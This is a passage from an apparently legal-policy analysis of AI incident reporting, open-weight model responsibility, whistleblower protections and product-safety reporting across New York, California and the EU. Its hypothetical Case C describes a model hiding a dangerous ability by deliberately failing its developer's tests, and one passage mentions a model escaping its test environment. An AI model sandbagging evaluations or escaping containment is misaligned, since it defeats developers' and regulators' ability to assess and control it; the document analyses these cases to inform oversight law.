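In New York, an outsider's report alone can give a developer a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, depending on what the report contains. The statute requires the developer to learn "facts", and a bare statement that its model is deceptive is little more than an opinion. Complete transcripts, dates and account details are facts, and they are stronger evidence if the developer can quickly match them with its own logs. The sender's expertise should count too. The developer can reasonably believe the result without reproducing it.

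In California, an outsider's report is less likely to be enough to start the deadline. A developer could plausibly argue that the report was only an allegation and that it did not discover an incident until it had checked. This argument weakens the longer the developer waits to start checking, though the statute sets no time limit for doing so.

Under the Code, an outsider's report can easily create a reasonable suspicion that a model contributed to a harm. But if no harm has occurred, even irrefutable evidence of a capability does not start the deadline for an incident report.

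### Delay through further investigation

A developer has the most room to delay in California, where it can say that it is still discovering what happened. The opportunity to amend a report and the instruction to interpret SB 53 liberally both weaken this excuse. In New York, a developer may investigate for as long as it likes and use what it finds to improve its report, but it must report within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine therefore advises developers to ensure that their internal processes let them distinguish a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time.

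Companies may also fear that an early report will look like an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal notes that the European Commission does not treat a serious incident report as one. The firm compares this with EU data-breach law, under which reporting does not automatically lead to sanctions, but is unsure whether the principle will hold in practice. Neither state law contains an equivalent statement.

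A dispute about timing may be hard to resolve later. LaRoche points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026) that the state laws require incident reports but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. To prove that a company discovered an incident two weeks earlier than it admits, California's attorney general might need internal messages and test results that the company has deleted. Signatories of the Code, by contrast, must keep their documentation on serious incidents for at least five years.

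A well-meant repair can also destroy evidence. If the developer retrains the model on day 2, nobody may be able to reproduce the original behaviour on day 6 unless the company has kept a copy. Providers of high-risk systems must inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes, but the state laws have no such rule.

New York's office has broad power to make rules, so it could fix some of these gaps by defining "reasonable belief" or setting a maximum period for checking an outsider's evidence. California's Office of Emergency Services lacks a comparable power, but it could publish guidance on how it interprets "discovering". Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors say the choices California still has to make include how to sort incident information.

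Federal officials may add another deadline. A White House task force said in October that developers must "immediately" disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a defence official in charge of designing the process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). That deadline would still need a starting point.

### A timeline for Case A

On day 0, outside researchers send the developer evidence that its released model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. On day 6, the developer reproduces some of the steps. On day 21, it reproduces the whole result.

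No incident deadline starts on any of these days, because the developer has only become more certain that the model has a capability, which is not an incident. If the developer has signed the Code, it may well have "reasonable grounds" to update its Model Report by day 6, but that duty has no fixed deadline for completing the update.

Another time limit might start on day 0. If the researchers are independent evaluators working under the Code's access rules, publication of their findings could be delayed by no more than 30 business days, until around day 42, though the exception for findings that would increase the risk might well apply. This limit may not protect researchers who used the model as ordinary customers.

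Suppose that on day 40 the police give the developer good evidence that an attacker has killed one person with a pathogen made with the model's help. The developer's deadline under the Code is day 50. It is open to dispute whether a single death is enough harm to meet the state definitions. If it is, and the attack carried a catastrophic risk, the deadlines are day 43 in New York and day 55 in California. If the developer also learns that the attacker is about to strike again, it must alert an appropriate authority by day 41. The earlier finding now has a legal effect, because it makes it hard for the developer to claim doubt about whether its model could have helped.

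### A timeline for Case C

In this version, the outside team sends records from ordinary use on day 0. The records suggest that the model has a dangerous ability and hid it by deliberately failing the developer's tests. On day 6, the developer confirms the ability and sees that the model's old test scores were far too low, but it can't yet rule out a badly designed test as the cause. On day 21, the developer confirms that the model failed deliberately.

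Assume that this behaviour meets the deception alternative. The deadlines then depend on which day supplies the necessary knowledge:

| If the clock starts on | New York deadline | California deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0, with the outsiders' records | Day 3 | Day 15 |
| Day 6, with partial confirmation | Day 9 | Day 21 |
| Day 21, with full confirmation | Day 24 | Day 36 |

In New York, the deadline is most likely day 9, because by day 6 the developer has the outsiders' records, its own confirmation of the ability and a suspicious gap in the test scores, which together should support a reasonable belief. If the original records included the model's plan to fail and the developer could verify them at once, the deadline would be day 3. A developer that waited until day 24 would be assuming that only its own determination starts the deadline.

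California's deadline is much harder to determine. The developer can argue that on day 6 it had discovered an ability but not a deception, which would give it until day 36. The state could answer that the evidence was already convincing on day 6, so the report was due on day 21. A cautious developer would file by day 21 and could amend the report later.

The Code sets no incident deadline in Case C, because the deception has not led to a listed harm. The 24-hour rule applies in either state only if the developer also discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk to someone's life or safety.

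## Who must report for open-weight and modified models

In Case D, a company downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it cheaply, and the resulting model shows a dangerous capability. Nobody has been harmed, so there is no serious incident in the EU, and in the two states only deception could create a critical safety incident. The finding could still call for a new risk assessment, and somebody may be hurt later. The original developer and the modifier could each argue that the duties belong to the other.

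### Whose computation makes a frontier developer

The state duties fall on frontier developers. Under the California Legislature's definition, a person qualifies only if "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the 10^26 threshold. The total includes computing power for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, uses the same words.

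Suppose the original developer in Case D used 3 × 10^26 operations and the modifier adds 10^24. If the original computation counts toward the modifier's total, that total is 3.01 × 10^26 and the modifier is a frontier developer. The counting rule partly supports this reading, because it includes the original training run without specifying who must have carried it out, and "a preceding foundation model" could be any developer's. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the threshold as cumulative across initial training and later modifications, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) summarises it similarly. Neither summary settles what happens when one company did the initial training and another made the modifications.

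On the better reading, only the modifier's own computation counts. That is 1% of the threshold, so the modifier is not a frontier developer. The definition depends on what "the person has used", and the modifier did not use computation that somebody else paid for years earlier. The counting rule still stops a developer from splitting one long training effort into stages that each stay below 10^26.

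Inheritance would also have strange results. A student who fine-tuned a large open-weight model over a weekend would become a frontier developer and have to report critical safety incidents. New York exempts academic research at its accredited universities, but California has no such exemption. In its findings, California's legislature refers to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" and leaves such companies to possible future legislation.

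Under the vetoed SB 1047, a model made by fine-tuning a covered model would have been covered only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. SB 53 has no separate minimum for fine-tuning. Legislators probably did not remove the minimum to cover every modification, since the same committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor".

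Counting only a company's own computation leaves a gap. If one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another continues the training with 5 × 10^25, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model. But neither company has used enough computation to be a frontier developer, so nobody has to report anything about it. A California court might close this gap by following the instruction to interpret SB 53 liberally. California's Department of Technology could also address it in its first recommendations on the definitions, due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider the views of the open-source community and whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

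The 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act covered some derivatives made by distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, the Act covered them if the developer spent at least $5 million on the process. The amended Act has no such rule.

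### Whether a derivative is one of the original developer's models

In both states, a frontier developer must report critical safety incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". If the modifier in Case D is not a frontier developer, only the original developer could have to report an incident involving the derivative. Whether it must do so depends on whether the derivative counts as one of "its" frontier models.

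The original developer would argue that a derivative belongs to the company that made it. SB 1047 supports this argument to some extent. The California Legislature's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session* summarises that bill as requiring reports about a covered model or any derivative "controlled by the developer". It would be odd if SB 53, which is worded more vaguely, covered derivatives that the developer does not control. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds that SB 53 "does not impose downstream liability", although a duty to report an incident is different from liability for it.

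The state could answer that an incident can *pertain* to the original model even if a derivative caused it. Suppose a modifier only removes a model's refusals, and an attacker then uses information about pathogens that the original model already contained. Most of the dangerous capability would have come from the original developer's weights. Both states also define "deploy" to include making a model available for modification, and catastrophic risk includes risk from deployment. A developer that publishes weights must therefore treat foreseeable modifications as part of its own catastrophic risk.

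The state's argument is convincing if the dangerous capability came from the original model but weak if the modifier added it, and in Case D nobody knows which happened.

The deception clause covers a model that deceives "the frontier developer", so a derivative that deceives only its modifier is outside the clause unless the modifier is a frontier developer. If the events of Case C happened to a small company running a derivative, they would probably not count as a critical safety incident. California encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold, but this does not help when the company that knows about the deception is not a frontier developer.

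### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The AI Act does not specify when a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. The European Commission (2025) says in its July guidelines that a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. In its FAQ, the Commission confirms the one-third test and says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

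For an original model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is a third of that, or 10^26. The modifier in Case D used 10^24, which is far below the threshold at one three-hundredth of the original computation. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is instead a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The modifier in Case D is below that too.

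If the original model was in the systemic-risk category, a modifier that crosses the threshold takes on all the Article 55 duties and must notify the Commission.

This test can miss a dangerous modification that uses little compute. The derivative in Case D shows a serious capability that the original did not show in testing, which seems to be a significant change in systemic risk. The AI Office could rely on that general principle, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment. But the modifier could point to the FAQ, which treats one-third as the deciding figure, and would have a good defence against a fine.

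The Commission's reason for the test matters more for Case D. The Commission considers that when a modification is above the threshold, the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee the change in systemic risk". This implies that an original provider can often foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should include them in its own risk assessment. Responsibility for assessing the risk of modifications below the threshold therefore stays largely with the original provider.

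### How the answer changes with the modifier's computation

The table shows whether the modifier is a frontier developer under the state laws or a provider under the EU's indicative test, with the original model held at 3 × 10^26 operations.

| Modifier's computation | States, if it inherits the original computation | States, if only its own counts | EU, original figure known | EU, original figure unknown and impossible to estimate |
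|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (Case D) | Yes | No | No | No |
| 5 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 5 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The answers in the third and fourth columns change at the same point, just above 10^26 operations, only because of the numbers in Case D. If the original model had used 9 × 10^26 operations, the EU threshold would rise to 3 × 10^26 while the state threshold stayed the same.

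If the computation used to train the original model counts toward the modifier's total, even a little fine-tuning could make the modifier a frontier developer. The modifier might argue that the word "material" in the counting rule excludes trivial changes, but the statutes don't specify how large a material change must be.

The last column means that an original developer's secrecy can make its modifiers subject to Article 55. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 operations to modify a model is well below the threshold if it knows how much compute was used to train the original, but above it if it can neither find nor estimate that figure. An open-weight model's number of parameters is public, so modifiers can often estimate the figure.

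Even as a frontier developer, the modifier in Case D could omit any assessment of catastrophic risk from its transparency report, unless it was also a large frontier developer.

### The original provider's duties after an open release

Publishing a model's weights does not remove the Article 55 duties. The AI Act exempts some open-source providers from preparing technical documentation, giving information to companies that build on the model and appointing an EU representative. None of these exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk. In the guidelines, the European Commission justifies relief from transparency duties by explaining that openness makes a model more transparent, but that reasoning would not justify relief from assessing and reducing risk.

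In the Code of Practice's glossary, the AI Office recognises that one model may have many versions, including versions "fine-tuned for different purposes". The definition does not specify whether another company's derivative is such a version. The guidelines suggest that it usually is not, because they treat later development as part of the same model only if the provider, or somebody acting for it, does the work. The answer is less clear when another company fine-tunes a model through the provider's interface, since control over the weights may help determine who modified the model.

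A signatory must still consider what others might do with its weights. The Code's list of risk sources includes a model's release strategy and how vulnerable the model is to having its guardrails removed. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be robust to adversarial pressure such as "fine-tuning attacks", taking into account how the company releases the model.

In Case D, the original developer should therefore examine the derivative even though another company made it. If the fine-tuning brought out an existing ability, the developer's elicitation before release fell short, and the developer probably has to update its Model Report. If the fine-tuning added the ability, the developer can say it measured its own model correctly, but it must then explain whether its assessment allowed for such a cheap modification. Either way, the developer probably has to update the report if it justified the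 release by arguing that the model and its likely derivatives were too weak to be dangerous.

Under Measure 9.1, signatories agree to "facilitate the reporting" of relevant information about serious incidents by downstream modifiers, other companies, users and third parties, who can report to the signatory or to the authorities. The measure doesn't bind modifiers, and it concerns serious incidents rather than capabilities, so the modifier in Case D could keep its discovery to itself without breaching it.

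An original developer could use its licence to require more of modifiers, such as reporting dangerous capabilities to it. The Commission accepts proportionate safety terms in open-source licences. The open-source exemption doesn't cover systemic-risk models, so their providers wouldn't lose it by adding such terms. But enforcing a reporting term against people who download the weights anonymously would be much harder.

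### What the original developer can know and correct

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can check its logs, add a filter and suspend a suspicious account, but it cannot do any of this for a copy on somebody else's computer. It can release a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

The Code's remedies are much less effective for open-weight models for the same reason. A signatory may have to withdraw or recall a model if the risk is unacceptable, but with open weights this mostly means taking down its own download page. Its commitment to protect the weights ends once it has published them. Under the Code's glossary, post-market monitoring lasts until the model's "retirement" from the market, so a developer that took down a dangerous model might argue that it could stop looking for new evidence about it. The AI Office could reply that a model is still on the market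 while other websites offer it.

Until then, the developer can learn about derivatives from public forums, social media and software repositories, which Measure 3.5 lists as possible sources. It may still not know who made a derivative, what data they used or whether they also changed its safeguards. These gaps matter because the state deadlines depend on what the developer has discovered or learned.

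Governor Hochul addressed this problem in her December 2025 approval memorandum for the first RAISE Act. According to the memorandum, as reproduced by Davis Wright Tremaine, if a frontier developer files an incident report about a frontier model "modified by an unaffiliated third party", the report may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge, "as appropriate".

The sentence suggests that the governor expected original developers to report at least some incidents involving derivatives, which supports the broader reading of "its frontier models". But the words "if any" leave open when a report is due, and a memorandum cannot create a duty that is not in the statute. The New York State Senate did not include the sentence in the amended Act. The nearest provision allows a large frontier developer to argue that another person or factor may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk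 or critical safety incident. This may help the developer dispute blame, but it does not excuse a failure to report.

A developer can say what it doesn't know even without the governor's sentence. New York's reporting form, like California's, is only required to ask for a few basic facts, and the developer may amend the report later.

### Kimi K2.5 and the position of foreign developers

Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in early 2026, is an example of how responsibility can move from a foreign developer to a company that modifies its model. In March, users noticed references to Kimi in Composer 2, a new model from the coding company Cursor. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor employee said that only about a quarter of the computation used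 for the final model came from Kimi K2.5.

Cursor had therefore used about three times as much computation as Moonshot, or nine times the EU's threshold of one-third of the original model's computation. According to Handy AI's *Model Drop*, Cursor's share was 85% for Composer 2.5, which was built on the same model. That is nearly six times the original computation. Few modifications were this large when the Commission wrote its guidelines.

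The European Commission's rule of thumb for estimating training computation is six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Moonshot's published figures for this series are 32 billion parameters active at a time and roughly 30 trillion tokens, which gives about 6 × 10^24 operations for Kimi K2.5, below the 10^25 at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The Commission also counts the computation behind any existing weights a developer starts from, so Composer 2's total would be about 2.4 × 10^25 on this estimate.

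On these rough numbers, Composer 2 would be presumed to carry systemic risk, even though Kimi K2.5, the model it is built on, would not. If Cursor, the American company that modified the model, offers Composer 2 in the EU, it would have the Article 55 duties unless it rebutted the presumption. Moonshot would have those duties for Kimi K2.5 only if the Commission designated that model separately. Neither model comes close to the state threshold of 10^26 operations, even if Cursor's total includes Moonshot's computation.

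Moonshot knew about this derivative. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it described Cursor's access to the model as part of an "authorized commercial partnership". But a developer has no such relationship with most people who download its weights.

A larger Chinese model could fall under all three laws. Under EU law, a developer places a model on the market when it first uploads the weights for download in the EU, even if another company runs the website. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. A developer can avoid becoming the provider by clearly excluding the EU from its distribution and use terms. If another company then builds the model into a system for the EU market, that company becomes the provider, even if it used no computation to modify the model.

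Neither state's definition of a frontier developer mentions nationality or location. New York's Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so it might cover a model if someone runs a downloaded copy on a server in Manhattan. California has no equivalent clause. Its legislators knew about Chinese open-weight models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a frontier model, but did not show that R1 had crossed the threshold.

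Enforcement would be harder than establishing coverage. The state attorney general would have to bring a civil action to collect the main penalties. A foreign company with no staff or property in the United States could contest the court's jurisdiction or not pay. The EU can also restrict a model's availability on its market, which gives it more influence over a company that wants European customers, but this does not affect copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

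## Whistleblowers and members of the public

Someone who works at a company may want to report a capability finding to an authority even if the company has no duty to do so. Whistleblower laws forbid the company from silencing or punishing that person for reporting, though they do not require the person to report. Some of these laws cover dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

California's SB 53 added section 1107.1 to the state's Labor Code, which protects certain employees who reveal that a catastrophic risk has created a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety. The danger only has to exist, so a capability finding can qualify even if it is not a critical safety incident. The section also protects employees who disclose that a frontier developer has violated SB 53.

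LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises this arrangement for relying on a vaguely defined group of employees to disclose catastrophic risks instead of requiring the company to disclose them.

### What an employee in California may disclose

Senator Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he thought SB 53 protected whistleblowers "before or after" harm occurs, and the text supports him. The newspaper's comparison with other whistleblower laws nevertheless lists SB 53 as giving no protection before harm. This is a misreading, because the newspaper treats the four kinds of critical safety incident as the main things an employee may report, while the whistleblower chapter uses that term only to define which employees it covers.

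The risk must also be large enough to count as catastrophic, and LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths apparently would not qualify. In addition, the danger must be to public health or safety. A model that could destroy $2 billion worth of financial records might pose a catastrophic risk, because property damage counts toward that definition, but it is doubtful whether an employee could call this a danger to anyone's health or safety.

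The chapter is broader than the incident rules in that it covers risks from any foundation model, so an employee may also disclose a danger from a frontier developer's smaller models.

The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses such a danger. This is a much lower standard than proof, and the employee may turn out to be wrong. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which supported an early draft, overstated the standard when she told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. But it is hard to judge whether a new capability could kill 50 people, and LawAI worries that this uncertainty will discourage employees from coming forward.

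### Covered employees and the people they can tell

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but a court may have to decide how broadly to read it. A broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, because a theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident, while a narrow reading would include only the members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks.

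Covered employees may take their concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list omits the press, the public, and the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' incident reports. The law does not define "federal authority," and LawAI doubts that the term includes members of Congress.

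An employee can also call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review. LawAI argues that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has not broken the law, although the attorney general may pass the report to other authorities.

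Large frontier developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Each month, the company must update the person who made the report. Each quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in the report. A capability finding that a middle manager has dismissed could reach the board this way.

A covered employee can use the internal channel with only a good-faith belief that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation applies only if the employee has reasonable cause for that belief. As LawAI explains, an employee who meets only the first standard would have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company discovered who had made the report and punished them. The law does not expressly forbid the company from trying to find out.

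### Retaliation and remedies

SB 53 also bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures, so a confidentiality agreement cannot lawfully stop a safety evaluator from calling the attorney general. Such agreements have been a problem in the industry. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage.

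If a developer fires an employee who made a protected disclosure, the employee must first show that the disclosure was probably a contributing factor. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A few missed deadlines would probably not meet this demanding standard if the company had tolerated them before.

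A court can order the developer to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The court must consider whether the retaliation would deter other covered employees from speaking up. An employee who wins can recover attorney's fees.

Commentators disagree about whether whistleblowers can recover damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages, while LawAI assumes that a successful employee could recover damages. Section 1107.1 does not mention damages, but it preserves remedies under other state laws, so an employee seeking damages would probably have to use one of those laws. The state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI, which is a hundredth of the maximum for breaking SB 53's other rules.

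### What other employees can report

Employees outside the covered group can still use California's general whistleblower law, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (California Legislature, 2024). It applies to every employee in every industry and allows reports to any government agency, including the Office of Emergency Services. But it protects reports of legal violations, and finding a dangerous capability in a model is not a violation.

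The general law becomes useful if the company mishandles the finding. A developer might violate SB 53 if it promised in its frontier AI framework to reassess a model after any serious finding and then didn't, or if it kept telling customers that the model was harmless after learning otherwise. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe that the developer had violated the law could report it, and the report would naturally describe the capability too.

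The general law does not protect an employee who reports a danger, such as a newly discovered capability, that breaks no rule. Industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, nevertheless opposed the new chapter on the ground that existing protections already covered AI safety. In a letter reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they also objected that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective.

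### The amendments of September 2025

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected all employees as well as contractors, board members and corporate officers. Legislators replaced this language between 2 and 5 September 2025, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledges that, as a result, the chapter does not protect third parties "such as red-teamers or auditors", whom companies often hire to look for dangerous capabilities.

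The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, told the newspaper that the narrower scope threatened transparency and accountability. The expert panel that advised California's governor had recommended protecting contractors too, and federal laws for the aviation, car and rail industries already protect them.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a co-sponsor of the bill, replied that if too many people were protected, more might use the protections unfairly against companies. Gandhi also wanted to protect trade secrets. Wiener defended the law as "a very bold new step" because it protects reports about practices that may be legal.

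Wiener's point is fair with respect to California's general law. Gandhi's is weaker because the chapter protects disclosures to officials and colleagues but not to journalists, and it exempts the reports from the state's public-records law. Adding contractors would have allowed more people to make reports, but it would not have made those reports public.

### New York's general law and the federal bills

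The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. New York relies on its general whistleblower law, which has no 50-casualty threshold and protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI explains that this law also protects contractors and covers significant harm to even one person, so New York protects more people who report capability findings than California does.

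No U.S. federal law protects AI employees specifically. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the bill would protect employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to people's health or safety, again with no casualty threshold. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also has whistleblower provisions.

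None of these proposals appears to have become law. The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for Grassley's bill in October 2026. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in their paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out evaluators who test models under contract and employees who report violations of state AI laws.

Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face break-in as an example. They think it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen that a model might escape its test environment and had warned the government. California's SB 53 would have helped a covered employee only if they could reasonably have believed that the risk was catastrophic.

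### Why the EU rules require a breach

EU law protects more kinds of people than California's does, but it covers fewer subjects. *Article 87 Reporting of infringements and protection of reporting persons* (2024) applies the EU's general whistleblower law, Directive 2019/1937, to reports of *infringements* of the AI Act. The directive protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees. This protection began in August 2026, although some member states may be late in applying it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

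Article 87 therefore does not cover a capability finding that involves no breach of the rules. The Directive does cover reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen, and conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules. This helps an employee whose managers have decided to ignore a finding, because refusing to reassess the model would probably infringe the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. An employee who contacts the authorities before the company has had time to respond has a much weaker claim. Unlike SB 53, the Directive can also protect someone who goes public, for example when a breach may pose an imminent danger to the public interest.

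Measure 8.3 of the AI Office's Code of Practice comes closer to covering the finding itself. Its examples of what a healthy risk culture might include are not retaliating against "any person" who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year. The information need not concern a breach. However, these are only examples, and the Code is voluntary. A fired employee could not sue under it, although the AI Office could ask a signatory to explain what happened.

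The AI Office has run its own reporting channel since the end of November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the channel's intended users. They can stay anonymous and still answer the Office's questions through a secure inbox. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* invites reports of "harmful practices or other violations", which is broad enough that someone might well submit a capability finding. But the Office accepting a report does not mean that the Directive protects the person who sent it. Nobody who used the tool in its first eight months had that protection, as Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* noted at the launch.

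### What an outside researcher can do

California and New York both provide for a form that members of the public can use, but only to report critical safety incidents. Anyone using California's form is asked to explain why the event qualifies, which the researchers in Case A could not truthfully do. The form is more useful in Case C, where an outsider with records of a model deceiving its developer may have evidence of a critical safety incident. Even then, California's Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from the public.

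A researcher who uses the form for a capability finding anyway should leave out details of a weapon, because the report may not be exempt from the public-records law. Cal OES describes its portal as confidential, but SB 53's exemption covers "a report of a critical safety incident", and it is uncertain whether that includes a report about something else.

The EU's public complaint channels are also poorly suited to reporting dangerous capabilities. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of general-purpose model providers. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* accepts these complaints, but only from companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. A researcher could work with one of these companies, or send the evidence to the scientific panel, which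 can alert the AI Office.

### Four people who know about Case B

In Case B, the developer's staff find that a released model can carry out a major cyberattack unaided. Suppose the developer keeps selling the model, has not yet broken any rule and tells no authority. The table shows whether the law would protect each person for reporting the danger to an appropriate authority, if they worked in the place named.

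| Who knows | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator on the staff | Yes, if the attack could endanger people | Probably, on the same condition | Doubtful |
| Engineer outside the safety team | Probably not | Probably, on the same condition | Doubtful |
| Contractor | No, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee | Probably, on the same condition | Doubtful |
| Outside researcher | No | No | No |

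The safety evaluator in California should explain how the attack could hurt people, for instance by shutting down a hospital or a power grid, because an estimate of financial damage may not be enough. The test records would help show that the danger is specific.

The engineer could take the finding to the evaluator, who can disclose it with much stronger protection. If the company later claims again that the model cannot carry out such attacks, the engineer can report that claim directly under the general law.

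The California contractor is in the worst position of the three insiders, with access to the same evidence but almost no protection under state law. The contractor could still send an anonymous report to the AI Office, which would give the office a specific reason to demand the developer's cyber evaluations. But the Directive would probably not help someone in San Francisco whose American client ended the contract, because member states apply it through their national laws.

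The outside researcher, who may have found the same ability independently, does not risk retaliation by an employer. But the developer could close the researcher's account or allege a breach of its terms of use, and none of these whistleblower laws would prevent that. The researcher can write to the developer, contact an authority informally or publish the result. Publication would make the result available to every authority at once, but also to attackers.

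## Product-safety laws that require reports before injury

Several product-safety laws require companies to report a danger even if nobody has been hurt, whereas whistleblower laws protect people who choose to report one. Companies that sell household goods, chemicals, vehicles, medical devices and software all have reporting duties, but the trigger differs from law to law.

A defect trigger requires a company to report a fault in its product. An information trigger requires it to report evidence of a serious risk, even if the product has no fault. An event trigger applies only after an event such as a breakdown or an attack, even if no one was hurt.

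### Consumer products

Section 15(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to immediately report information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product breaks certain safety standards, has a defect that could create a substantial product hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Under the U.S. Code's *Substantial product hazards*, a defect creates such a hazard if it poses a substantial risk of injury, for instance because the company has sold many defective units or the risk is severe.

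The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Substantial Product Hazard Reports* (2018), which interprets the reporting duty, tells firms not to wait for a serious injury before reporting. In one of its examples, a power tool comes without adequate warnings, and foreseeable use or misuse could injure somebody. The tool is defective even though no injuries have been reported.

A firm has 24 hours to report once its information reasonably supports one of these conclusions. If the information is unclear, the firm may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days. The Consumer Product Safety Commission also treats a firm as knowing whatever it would have learned by checking complaints with due care. New York's RAISE Act is more lenient on this point, because its 72-hour deadline depends on facts the developer has actually learned.

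Reporting is not a confession. A firm can report and expressly deny that its product is dangerous.

### Chemicals

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act has applied since 1977 to anyone who manufactures, imports, processes or distributes a chemical. They must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical "presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment". The chemical does not have to be defective, so the duty can cover a solvent that causes cancer even if it is exactly what its maker intended to sell.

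Under the EPA's guidance, published in the Federal Register (2003), whether a risk is substantial depends on how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. For the gravest effects on people, such as cancer, birth defects and death, the agency gives likelihood little weight and treats the chemical's presence in commerce as enough evidence of exposure. Companies may not consider the chemical's economic or social benefits.

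The evidence need not be conclusive, but it must reliably link the effect to the chemical. Animal experiments count, and preliminary results from unfinished studies can too. For laboratory tests on cells, a company may consider whether other evidence supports the results before it decides whether to report them.

A company counts as having obtained information once any employee "capable of appreciating the significance" of that information obtains it. The company then has 30 days to report, except in a contamination emergency, when it must telephone at once. The EPA used to allow 15 working days but extended the period after companies asked for more time. In its published answers to companies' questions, the EPA says that negligence or deliberately avoiding information is no excuse.

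Under the guidance in the Federal Register, employees who can understand the significance of the information also have a personal duty to report it. A company can relieve most of them of this duty by setting up an internal reporting procedure, but it must then tell them in writing whether it passed their report to the EPA. California allows AI safety evaluators to report a danger but does not require them to.

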